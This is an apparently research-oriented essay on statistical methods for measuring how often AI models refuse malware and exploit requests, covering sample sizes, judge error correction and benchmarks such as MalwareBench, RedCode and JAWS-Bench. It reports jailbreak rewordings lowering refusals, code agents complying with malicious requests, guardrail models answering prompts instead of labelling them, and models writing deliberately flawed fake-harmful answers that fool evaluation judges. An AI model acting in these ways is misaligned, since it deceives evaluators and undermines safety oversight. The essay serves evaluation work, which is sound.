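Developers often want to claim that a model's failure rate, $f$, is below some limit. The chance of $n$ refusals in a row is $(1-f)^n$. If that chance is 5% or less at the limit, an unbroken run of refusals rules out the limit with 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

| To show that the failure rate is below | Refusals needed, with no failures (arithmetic) |
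|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The upper limit after $n$ refusals is roughly $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. For ten refusals, the exact limit is 26%. The previous interval extended to a failure rate of 31% because it was two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, while this bound has the whole 5% at one end.

The 27 malware categories in Young and Moody's prompt bank average about 58 prompts each. A model could refuse every prompt in a typical category and still narrowly miss the 5% limit.

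One failure in 59 prompts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 5% to 7.8%. A tester who responds by adding prompts until the result looks better, or by deciding that the failed prompt was a bad one, no longer has a 95% guarantee. Testers need to settle the number of prompts and the rules for excluding them before the test.

### Is nine out of ten better than six?

Suppose model A refuses nine of ten prompts and model B refuses six of another ten. Chance could easily produce this gap of 30 percentage points, according to Fisher's exact test.

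The 20 responses include five failures. If the models were equally good, those five failures would be scattered at random among the responses. The chance that at least four of them would fall on model B is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{4} + \binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{2352}{15504} \approx 0.15.$$

Chance could equally have given Model A the lower score, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.30. Two identical models would differ by at least this much in about 30% of such tests. If one model refuses all ten prompts, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the other refuses five or fewer.

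This does not show that the models are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is very conservative with small samples and suggest a Bayesian comparison that starts by treating all refusal rates as equally likely. Applied to these numbers, it gives a 93% probability that A has the higher true rate. Someone who has to choose a model today could reasonably pick A, but the evidence is too weak for a published ranking. If the counts were 90 and 60 out of 100, there would be almost no doubt that A's true rate is higher.

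Testers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and pairing cancels out much of that variation. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, as in an example from Miller, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller gives the reduction as a third, but the figures in the example give a half.

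McNemar's test is the standard paired test for yes-or-no results. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree and checks whether the disagreements favour one model more often than a coin toss would. In the most favourable case for A, A refuses everything B refuses plus three more prompts. The exact p-value is then $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. The less cautious mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.125. Neither is convincing. Even when every disagreement favours the same model, the exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% level, and the mid-p version needs five.

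Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for small tests, and Bonett and Price's method for putting an interval around the difference. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method proposed by Bowyer and colleagues, and it ran much faster. Readers can do a paired comparison themselves only if testers publish the result for each prompt, not just percentages.

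### Ten categories at once

A general safety test might have ten categories with ten prompts in each. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is exactly 90% in all of them. The chance of eight or more refusals in one category is

$$0.9^{10} + 10(0.9^9)(0.1) + 45(0.9^8)(0.1^2) \approx 0.930.$$

The chance that all ten categories show at least eight refusals is $0.930^{10} \approx 0.48$, so there is about a 52% chance that at least one will show seven or fewer. On average, three or four others will show a perfect ten. A reader who sees "malware: 70%" next to "fraud: 100%" may conclude that the model is worse at refusing malware requests, although in this example it is equally likely to refuse both.

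A tester who reports intervals for ten categories can widen each one so that all ten are correct together 95% of the time. Each interval then needs a confidence level of about 99.5%, and ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 55%. The tester can also respond to a surprisingly low score by writing new prompts in that category and testing again. The second result is easier to interpret because nobody selected it for being low.

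Comparing many models causes the same difficulty. Young compared ten guardrail models, which form 45 pairs, and used the Bonferroni correction to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to $0.05/45 \approx 0.0011$. That works with 1,445 prompts, but in a category of ten, the exact McNemar test could never meet this threshold. Even if one model refused all ten prompts and another refused none, the p-value would be about 0.002. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when models share the same prompts, so Arawjo recommends alternatives that lose less power, including the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items.

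### Eleven versions of the same request

Reworded versions of one request overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate requests. For example, the 3,520 MalwareBench prompts from Li and colleagues are 320 requests, each written in 11 jailbreak forms.

Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if results for versions of the same request are no more alike than results for different requests, and 1 if all versions of a request always get the same result. With $m$ versions of each request, $n$ prompts are worth about

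$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. If $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,520 prompts are worth $3520/6 \approx 587$. If $\rho = 0.1$ they are worth 1,760, and if $\rho = 1$ they are worth 320, the number of original requests. MalwareBench divides its requests into 29 categories, so an average category has about 121 prompts, which would be worth only about 20 at a correlation of 0.5.

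The 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary a lot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same software project. Versions of one malware request seem closer to the maths problems. However, jailbreak forms differ much more than maths problems in which only the names and numbers change, so their correlation may be lower than 0.74.

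Qiu's maths experiment shows that the number of prompts can be misleading when many of them share a template. A small Qwen model answered problems in sets of 100. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.65 percentage points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates. Confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

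Clustered standard errors correct for this by accounting for how similar the results are within each group. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error. But the correction needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem were also too narrow in small tests, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better. When Qiu resampled whole templates instead of single problems, coverage was still only 85% with ten templates.

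Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and using it to widen the interval. On the maths problems this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. A team testing a new model on MalwareBench could do the same with prompt-level results from older models.

MalwareBench's 11 jailbreak forms are themselves a small sample. Adding more malware requests would make the average across those 11 forms more precise, but would not show how a model handles other forms.

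Pooling results from several models doesn't add prompts. Young reports an 88.9% error rate across models on a category of ten borderline prompts, which is consistent with 80 errors in 90 judgements. Those judgements are fairly good evidence of how a group of guardrail models handled those ten prompts, but much weaker evidence of how they handle borderline requests in general.

### More runs or more prompts?

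Anthropic's test of Claude Code ran 61 malicious requests ten times each, and Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs. If the runs were independent, the simple formula would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the model always responded to a given request in the same way, repeating the requests would add no information, and the margin would be about 7.4 points. The right margin for malicious requests in general is between the two.

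NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates two questions that a single percentage tends to blur. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Anthropic could measure the first for its 61 requests as precisely as it liked by running them more often. For the second, more runs help only up to a point. In Miller's notation, with $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

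$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{average variance within a question}}{K}\right).$$

Raising $K$ shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

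The NIST report recommends statistical models that separately estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In its example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but results on one task varied more between questions and less between repeated answers than results on the other. A refusal test could use the same method to find out whether its failures come from a few requests that models nearly always help with or from many that they occasionally help with.

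Every interval so far is calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of some larger population, but testers usually choose, write or filter them. If that selection is biased, even a narrow interval can miss the generalized accuracy for that population. The intervals also rest on the assumption that the judge correctly identified every refusal.

### One attempt or a hundred

A failure rate per attempt can look much safer than it is for a model that people can query repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting harmful help, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

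$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The 63% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If 1% of requests always get help and the other 99% never do, someone who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times has only a 1% chance of getting help. 63% is the highest possible chance over 100 attempts when the average failure rate is 1% and repeated runs of the same request are independent.

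Claude Code's 9.7% failure rate on 61 requests is consistent with a wide range of results over repeated attempts. If every request had that same failure rate, about 64% of them would get help at least once in ten attempts. If the failures came from six requests that nearly always got help, only about 10% would.

A real attacker can also reword the request after each refusal and may succeed more often than these calculations suggest. But a company that notices a hundred suspicious requests can suspend the account. The per-attempt rate doesn't account for either effect.

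The chance of a long run of refusals is difficult to estimate from a few attempts. Suppose a tester runs a prompt ten times and estimates the chance of 60 straight refusals by raising the observed refusal rate to the power of 60. Ten refusals out of ten give an estimate of 100%, nine out of ten give about 0.2%, and no estimate in between is possible. A model that fails to refuse a prompt 1% of the time has a 55% chance of refusing it 60 times in a row, a value this method cannot produce from ten attempts.

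*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested an alternative that estimates how success rates are distributed across all the tasks, then uses that distribution to predict repeated success. With ten trials per task, it reduced the average error in predicting 60 successes in a row from about 12 percentage points to 5. The tasks included maths and science questions, not refusals, but the statistical problem is the same. Simple corrections for clustering may not work for scores based on repeated attempts. Qiu's widened intervals worked for single attempts, but when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time with ten templates.

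### Planning a test with several strata

Suppose a team tests four kinds of request separately: malware programs, knowledge about malware, exploit programs and knowledge about exploits. The team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5% in each of these groups, which statisticians call strata.

The smallest possible plan has 59 independent prompts per stratum and allows no failures. But a good model would often fail this test. With a true failure rate of 1%, it has only a 55% chance of refusing all 59 prompts in one stratum and a 9% chance of doing so in all four. Using more prompts and allowing a few failures gives the same protection against a bad model and is fairer to a good one:

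| Failures allowed per stratum | Prompts per stratum | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes one stratum | Chance that it passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 9% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 34% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 58% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 86% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution and assume that results are independent, including between strata. The last plan needs $4 \times 181 = 724$ prompts. It needs no correction for having four strata, because a model has to pass all of them. If the true failure rate is 5% or higher in even one stratum, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing that stratum, and therefore of passing the whole test. A team that wanted to advertise whichever strata went well would need a stricter threshold.

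The 724 prompts should be separate requests. The team can add rewordings to see whether the wording matters, but it should count only the original requests when it applies the table. It can also run each request ten times, for 7,240 runs in total, and count a request as a failure if any run gives harmful help. The 5% limit then applies to the share of requests that get harmful help within ten tries, even if the runs are not independent.

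Measuring false refusals requires a separate sample of legitimate requests. If the false refusal rate is around 10%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 139 prompts, since $1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 / 0.05^2 \approx 138.3$. Measuring the rate separately for malware and exploit topics would take 278.

For comparing two models on the same prompts, Miller's sample-size formula becomes, with one run per prompt,

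$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in refusal rates that the team wants to detect and $d$ is the share of prompts on which the models disagree. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If one model refuses 90% and the other 80%, and they disagree on 20% of prompts, the team needs about 150 prompts, so 181 per stratum would be enough. Smaller differences are far more expensive. Miller's own example, with somewhat different assumptions, gives about 969 questions for a difference of 3 points. That figure relies on the mistaken reduction of a third, and with the correct half it falls to about 727.

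A team that can run only 60 requests could put them all in one stratum or split them evenly across the four. If it puts them all in one and the model refuses every request, the failure rate there is below 5%. If it splits them and the model again refuses every request, the average failure rate across the four is also below 5%, but the rate in any one stratum could be as high as 18%.

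## How is a refusal recognised and scored?

A response to a malware request can open with an apology and end with a complete program. It can also contain an incomplete program, a description without code, or code that looks dangerous but does nothing. Testers have to decide which of these count as refusals, and their choice of method can change a published refusal rate by 20 percentage points or more.

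They use five main methods, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it checks | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Whether the response contains words such as "I can't help" | Counts an apology followed by code as a refusal |
| Language-model judge | What the response appears to provide | Counts a harmless substitute as harmful help |
| Malware scanner | Whether security products recognise the code | Misses malware unlike anything they have seen |
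| Expert reading | Whether a specialist thinks the response would help an attacker | Overlooks a bug that stops the code from working |
| Running the code | What the code does in an isolated environment | Counts malware as harmless because its target is missing |

Partial answers are a problem for all five. If a model explains how a worm works and writes all the code except the part that spreads it, two experts could reasonably disagree about whether it refused, so the tester needs a written rule.

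### Judging by reading

Searching responses for stock refusal phrases takes almost no computation, but it overstates safety when a model apologises and then helps. It also understates safety when a model declines without using one of those phrases, for example by offering advice on defending against malware.

A language-model judge handles most of these cases. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of measuring harmfulness, found that such judges were good at recognising refusals and redirections but overrated empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. Malware judges make similar mistakes. In *RedCodeAgent* (2025), people checked malware responses that a judge had counted as successful attacks. Most contained fairly complete malicious code, but some were unfinished fragments or outlines.

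Harmless substitutes are harder to spot. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers told more than 80 models to write responses that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. The fakes fooled all eight judges tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Some models also chose to write fakes when they were free to refuse or help instead. A test that counts fakes as harmful help makes these models look less safe than they are. The study wasn't about code, and running a fake program would often reveal its flaws.

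### MalwareBench: a refusal score and a quality score

MalwareBench (Li et al., ACL 2025) uses a judge that scores each response twice. The judge first records whether the model refused, then grades the answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (harmful code), with harmful descriptions at 3. Among responses that aren't refusals, the second score distinguishes irrelevant answers from malware.

Li and colleagues tested 29 models and report that the average refusal rate fell from 60.93% on the 320 original requests to 39.92% on the 3,520 reworded versions. The first figure doesn't match the paper's tables, which give 61.12% for twelve of the models and 49.65% for all 29. If the 39.92% is an average over all 29 models, the fall across the same models is about 10 percentage points, not 21.

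Experts labelled 300 responses, and GPT-4o gave exactly the same grade as the experts on 203 of them (67.67%). Agreement rises to 241 responses (80.33%) if any two grades in the same half of the scale count as a match, but a judge could then mistake a description of malware for the malware itself and still be counted as correct.

The choice of judge also greatly affected the average refusal rate, which was 45.05%, 63.20% or 40.68% depending on which of three judges scored the responses. That range of about 22.5 points is slightly wider than the fall the paper attributes to jailbreaks. Anyone comparing a MalwareBench score with an older one should first check that both studies used the same judge.

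Judges can disagree about individual responses and still produce similar overall compliance rates. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of responses to harmful requests. But the compliance rate of a model with the paper's defence stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever judge the researchers used. Nearly all of the defended model's responses were probably clear refusals, which are easy for judges to agree on.

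A panel of judges can reduce the influence of any one model. Young and Moody cite research in which a panel of models from several developers outperformed a single large judge and was less biased towards responses from a judge's own model family. A panel's scores still need to be checked against human ratings. Their paper on the expanded prompt bank, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), cites a correlation of only 0.59 between GPT-4's and people's safety ratings of conversations. The high agreement reported for that bank is on prompts, not responses.

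### RedCode: checking what happened

*RedCode* scores its 4,050 execution cases with scripts rather than a language-model judge. Each case is a request for a code agent to carry out a risky operation, such as deleting an important system file. After each run, a script examines the agent's response, the output of its code and the state of the container it worked in. If the task was to delete a file, the script checks whether the file still exists.

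The script records whether the agent rejected the request, tried and failed, or succeeded. Recording failed attempts separately keeps them from being counted as refusals. For operations that leave no lasting trace, such as reading a file, the script checks the output for expected words. This is weaker evidence than a missing file, because the same words could appear for another reason.

The 4,050 cases are based on 750 Python programs, 30 for each of 25 risky scenarios. The team translated 600 of these into Bash and then described all 1,350 programs in two kinds of ordinary language, so the cases overlap heavily.

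RedCode uses GPT-4 to grade each response to its 160 malware requests, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a complete program that does everything the request describes. It also uses a compiler to check whether the code runs, and VirusTotal to check whether any antivirus product recognises it as malicious.

The same model can look very different depending on which of these checks is used. GPT-4o refused 19.4% of the requests (31), the judge considered 69.4% of its responses (111) correct, and VirusTotal flagged 3.8% (six).

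RedCode interprets the low VirusTotal figure as a sign that malware written by models is far less malicious than malware written by people. That may be true, but antivirus products rely heavily on resemblance to known malware, so a newly written program could work and still go undetected. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, although a flag is good evidence that it is harmful.

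The judge's figures may also be inflated for models tested as code agents, which could see the judge's score and comments and tailor their revisions to them. With this feedback, the share of DeepSeekCoder's responses that the judge rated correct rose from 49.4% to 79.4%, but the share that VirusTotal flagged stayed at 4.4%.

### Refusal and working malware in separate columns

In the RedCode study, CodeLlama-13B tested on its own and GPT-3.5 tested as an agent both refused 30.6% of malware requests. However, the judge rated 49.4% of CodeLlama's responses correct, compared with 32.5% of GPT-3.5's. Reporting only refusal rates would make the two systems look equally safe.

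*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for code agents on JAWS-Bench in four columns. The first counts responses in which the agent complied. The second counts those in which a judge also considers the result harmful, the third those in which the code also has no syntax errors, and the fourth those in which it also runs to completion without errors in a container. Every column is a share of all requests, so the numbers can't rise from left to right.

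The table gives averages for the six models tested from all three starting points. The averages for the empty folder are recalculated, because the published ones include a seventh model.

| Starting point | Complied | Harmful | No syntax errors | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 56% | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| One unfinished malicious file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Unfinished malicious project | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

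Agents complied more often when they started with one unfinished file than with an empty folder, but they produced far less code that ran. GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 33% to 98%, while the share of requests that produced working malware fell from 19% to 7%. The main reason for the fall was that agents made mistakes inserting their code, putting it in the wrong place at least once in roughly half of the single-file runs.

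A developer who saw only the last column might underestimate the danger of unfinished files, because the agents were willing to help and a newer model that edits files more reliably could produce running code for most of the requests they accepted. Someone who saw only the first column would overestimate how much usable malware these agents had produced.

A program can finish without errors but fail to steal anything or do any other harm, especially in a container with restricted network access. The rule could also miss working malware, because spyware meant to run until somebody stops it may never finish.

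Saha and colleagues checked their judges against their own reading of 100 results and found three disagreements about harm, all on results that either the judge or the researchers had called unclear. They also found no mistakes in 50 verdicts on whether code ran, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 93%. Outside raters would have made the check more convincing, since the researchers had designed the judges.

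Judging an agent is harder when the evidence is spread over a long record of its actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents stay within their limits. Three people labelled each of 200 samples, and the researchers compared the majority label with verdicts from recent Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek models. The models agreed strongly with people on specific questions, such as whether an agent had exhausted a resource. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did.

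### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the refusal rate that a perfect judge would have found. Suppose a judge labels 60% of responses as refusals. It correctly recognises 95% of true refusals and 80% of non-refusals, so it wrongly labels 20% of non-refusals as refusals. If the true refusal rate is $r$, then

$$0.60 = 0.95\,r + 0.20\,(1-r), \qquad r = \frac{0.60-0.20}{0.75} \approx 0.53.$$

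The true rate is about 53%, seven points lower than the judge's labels suggest. In general, if $p$ is the observed refusal rate, $q_1$ the share of refusals that the judge recognises and $q_0$ the share of non-refusals, the corrected rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to correct for errors in medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges.

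The direction of the error depends on the true rate. These figures are for the same judge:

| True refusal rate | Rate the judge would report on average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 53% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 99% | 94% |

The judge's errors make a lax model look better than it is and a very strict one look worse. The second problem matters for tests that allow few failures, such as the plan that allows four in 181 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 96% chance of passing with a perfect judge, but only about a 2% chance with this one, which mistakes one refusal in twenty for help. The tester can avoid most of this problem by having a person read every response the judge labels a failure, typically about ten of the 181.

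A judge with fixed error rates also makes differences look smaller. If this judge had scored MalwareBench, the reported fall of 21 points under rewording would correspond to a true fall of $21/0.75 = 28$ points. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on plain and reworded prompts, which may not be true.

Testers estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ by comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on a sample of responses, and the confidence interval has to allow for errors in those estimates. Suppose the judge labels 300 of 500 responses as refusals, and a check against people's labels on another 100 refusals and 100 non-refusals gives the error rates above. The method in Lee and colleagues then gives an interval of about 45% to 61%. Ignoring the judge's mistakes gives a narrower interval, 56% to 64%, that doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 53%.

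Even with an unlimited number of test prompts, the margin of error would still be nearly 6 points because only 200 responses have human labels. In this example it would be better to label more non-refusals than refusals, since the judge's performance on non-refusals is less certain. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample to find out which kind needs more labels.

The correction requires separate error rates for refusals and non-refusals, which test developers often don't publish. Li and colleagues report a false positive rate and a false negative rate for their judge, but these and the agreement rate add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the checked responses. Overall agreement isn't enough, because a judge with 80% agreement could make both kinds of mistake equally often or almost entirely one kind.

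The formula can also give rates below 0% or above 100%. If the judge in the example labelled 97% of responses as refusals, the corrected rate would be about 103%. Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. A small excess can be due to chance, but a large one suggests the judge performs differently on the test responses than it did on the sample.

### A correction that fits one model but not another

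Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model saves money on human labels, but it works only if the judge is equally accurate on each model's responses. For example, the judge might recognise only 65% of Model B's non-refusals if B often puts a long warning before its code, but do better on Model A if A either refuses plainly or helps plainly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
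| True refusal rate | 53% | 50% |
| Judge's recognition of refusals | 95% | 95% |
| Judge's recognition of non-refusals | 80% | 65% |
| Observed refusal rate | 60% | 65% |
| Rate corrected with A's figures | 53% | 60% |

After the correction, B's measured refusal rate is seven percentage points higher than A's, although its true rate is three points lower. Testing more prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain.

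Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. The test compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on correct answers to biology questions rather than on refusals. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. The better of the two judges had a $J$ of 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

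The judge in the refusal example has a $J$ of 0.75. The formula divides by $J$, so mismatches cause larger errors as $J$ falls. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where $J$ started at 0.3, a shared correction eventually did worse than no correction. A method called PPI++ performed better. It starts from the human labels for each model and refines the estimate with the judge's labels on other responses, so people must check a sample from every model.

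Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing a correction across models. Sharing then saves much less work than intended, at least the first time a judge is used on a set of models. For refusal tests, the extra work seems worthwhile whenever two models differ in style, because a judge's mistakes are likely to depend on how a model phrases its warnings and partial answers.

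### Should some failures count for more?

An ordinary refusal rate gives every failure the same weight. RedCode's execution cases include deleting essential system files and running code with programming weaknesses, such as a poor source of random numbers. The paper lists at least nine of the 25 scenarios as mainly technical bugs, and each counts as much as a destructive operation.

Suppose Agent A rejects 80% of requests in the other sixteen scenarios and 10% in those nine, while Agent B rejects 40% and 90%. With equal weights, B has the higher overall rejection rate, at 58% against 55%. If each of the sixteen counts three times as much as a technical bug scenario, A has the higher rate, at 69% against 48%.

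Averaging grades can hide differences between models, because the scale sets how much each outcome counts. RedCode scores a refusal 0, incomplete code 2 and a full program 5. A model that refuses six requests and writes four complete programs therefore averages 2, the same as a model that writes ten incomplete programs, although only the first has produced complete malware.

It isn't obvious who should choose the weights. A model's developer knows the product but benefits from weights that raise its score. Test builders are more independent but may know little about how much harm different kinds of malware do to victims. Users also have different concerns. A hospital may fear ransomware most, while a newspaper may worry more about spyware on its reporters' phones.

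Even experts would have to decide how to combine the seriousness of an attack with the chance that the code works. In the JAWS-Bench results, adware (which shows unwanted advertising) ran in 56% of cases, while rootkits (which hide an attacker's presence deep in a system) ran in about 27%. Most people would consider a working rootkit worse than working adware, but how much worse is a matter of judgement.

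Weights also make a small test less precise. If ten of 100 prompts count ten times as much as the others, and results vary about equally across prompts, the weighted rate is only about as precise as an unweighted rate from 33 prompts:

$$\frac{(10\times10 + 90\times1)^2}{10\times10^2 + 90\times1^2} = \frac{36{,}100}{1{,}090} \approx 33.$$

More than half of the score then depends on ten prompts, and a judge's mistake on any of them counts ten times. A tester who wants to emphasise serious attacks can instead write more prompts about them and publish the failure rate on those prompts separately. If the tester also publishes the result for each prompt, readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking of models changes.

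## Does the result hold for new wording, longer conversations and agents?

A guardrail that does well on published test prompts can do badly on unpublished ones. In Young's November 2025 study of ten guardrail models, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy. It correctly labelled 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of the prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the model's training data contained the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination). That may explain part of the gap, but the published figures suggest that much of it has other causes.

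### The 145 new prompts

Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public sources: JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new. Each model labelled each prompt once.

| Category | Prompts | Labels wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| New: business setting | 28 | 96.8% |
| New: borderline questions | 10 | 88.9% |
| New: complex scenarios | 10 | 84.4% |
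| New: social pressure | 10 | 84.4% |
| New: research setting | 47 | 76.6% |
| Public: jailbreaks found online | 401 | 56.9% |
| Public: second jailbreak collection | 299 | 54.8% |
| Public: JailbreakBench, ten categories | 100 | 8.9% to 27.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 510 | 17.4% |

Young's results table has no row for malware or remote code execution. JailbreakBench's harmful requests include about ten on malware and hacking, but Young gives only a range across the benchmark's ten categories. None of the published examples of new prompts asks for a program. The closest to malware asks how ransomware works, supposedly for a thesis. The study therefore provides very little evidence about requests for malicious code.

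Six of the eight new harmful categories have only ten prompts each, too few for a precise rate. Three of those six (direct requests for dangerous help, attempts to override instructions, and mental health crises) are missing from the published table.

### Is contamination the cause?

About 38% of the public prompts are harmless (500 of 1,300), compared with 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A guardrail that allows every prompt would therefore score 31 points higher on the public prompts than on the new ones (38% versus 7%), even if it had memorized none of the prompts.

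Young doesn't report accuracy on harmful prompts separately for the two groups, so the last column below gives the range that the other published figures allow. Where a model falls in that range depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts it labelled correctly.

| Guardrail model | Public | New | Gap in points | Gap on harmful prompts only (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
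| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's gap remains, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's almost disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed nearly 80% of harmful prompts in both groups. Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small gap, but on these prompts its gap is no clearer than LlamaGuard-3-8B's.

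The new prompts also differ from the public ones in framing. According to Young, JailbreakBench's requests are openly harmful, while most of the new prompts place the harmful purpose in a plausible professional setting. The new prompts might therefore be harder even for a model that had seen neither group.

The missing categories offer a rough test of this. Subtracting the five published categories from the totals implies that at least about 65% of the models' labels on the 30 remaining harmful prompts were correct, against 15% on the 105 prompts in the published categories. These figures are approximate because the paper's tables don't agree on every detail. But all 135 harmful prompts were equally new, so novelty alone can't explain why the models failed on some kinds and not others.

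Some of the expected labels are also questionable. One borderline question is about which household chemicals people should never mix. The answer is ordinary safety advice, but judging by the counts, the expected label for the whole category was "refuse". In another new prompt, a customer pleads for a refund after the return deadline. A shop's chatbot might have to refuse, but a guardrail model trained to detect dangerous content should not flag the request. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), but they may all have applied a different policy from the one a guardrail model learned.

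Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination and that a change in the kind of prompt could produce the same gap. Qwen3Guard's loss of more than 50 points on harmful prompts is still a serious warning to anyone who expects requests in a professional setting, but it isn't good evidence that the model memorised the public prompts.

### Guardrail models that answered the prompt

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also gave no label in 11.1% of its responses and answered the prompt as a chatbot would. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6%. Young calls this "helpful mode" and suggests that these models, which started out as general assistants, had reverted to their earlier training.

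Some of these answers contained material the guardrail should have blocked, including scripts for manipulating people. But the percentages don't show how often the content was harmful, because they come from an automatic search for long, conversational responses, and only a sample was checked by hand. The published examples include a customer-service dialogue and a spoof news story about coffee making people immortal. In a more worrying example, Nemotron-Safety-8B played an assistant without restrictions. Young also limited responses to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which leaves little room for the "complete disinformation articles" the paper describes.

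In many products, a program checks the guardrail model's output for a label, so the user would never see this text. The main risk then depends on what the program does when it finds no label. If it lets the request through, the guardrail has failed just as if it had answered "safe". If it blocks the request, it will turn away some harmless users.

Missing labels may have been common. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B got about half of the harmful prompts wrong, but according to Young's error analysis it labelled only 12.5% of all harmful prompts safe, which would leave more than a third without a usable label. Counting these cases separately would help a developer decide whether to retrain the model or fix the software that reads its output.

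The instructions around a prompt can matter as much as the prompt. Young tested five of the models with seven instruction formats. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point, although Qwen3Guard appears fragile under another kind of rewording.

### Matched prompts

To separate novelty from difficulty, a tester can write a new counterpart for each public prompt, with the same goal and the same degree of openness, and then write both again in a professional setting. People who don't know which prompts are new should check that the pairs are equally hard. Suppose a guardrail model catches these shares:

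| | Direct request | Professional setting |
|---|---|---|
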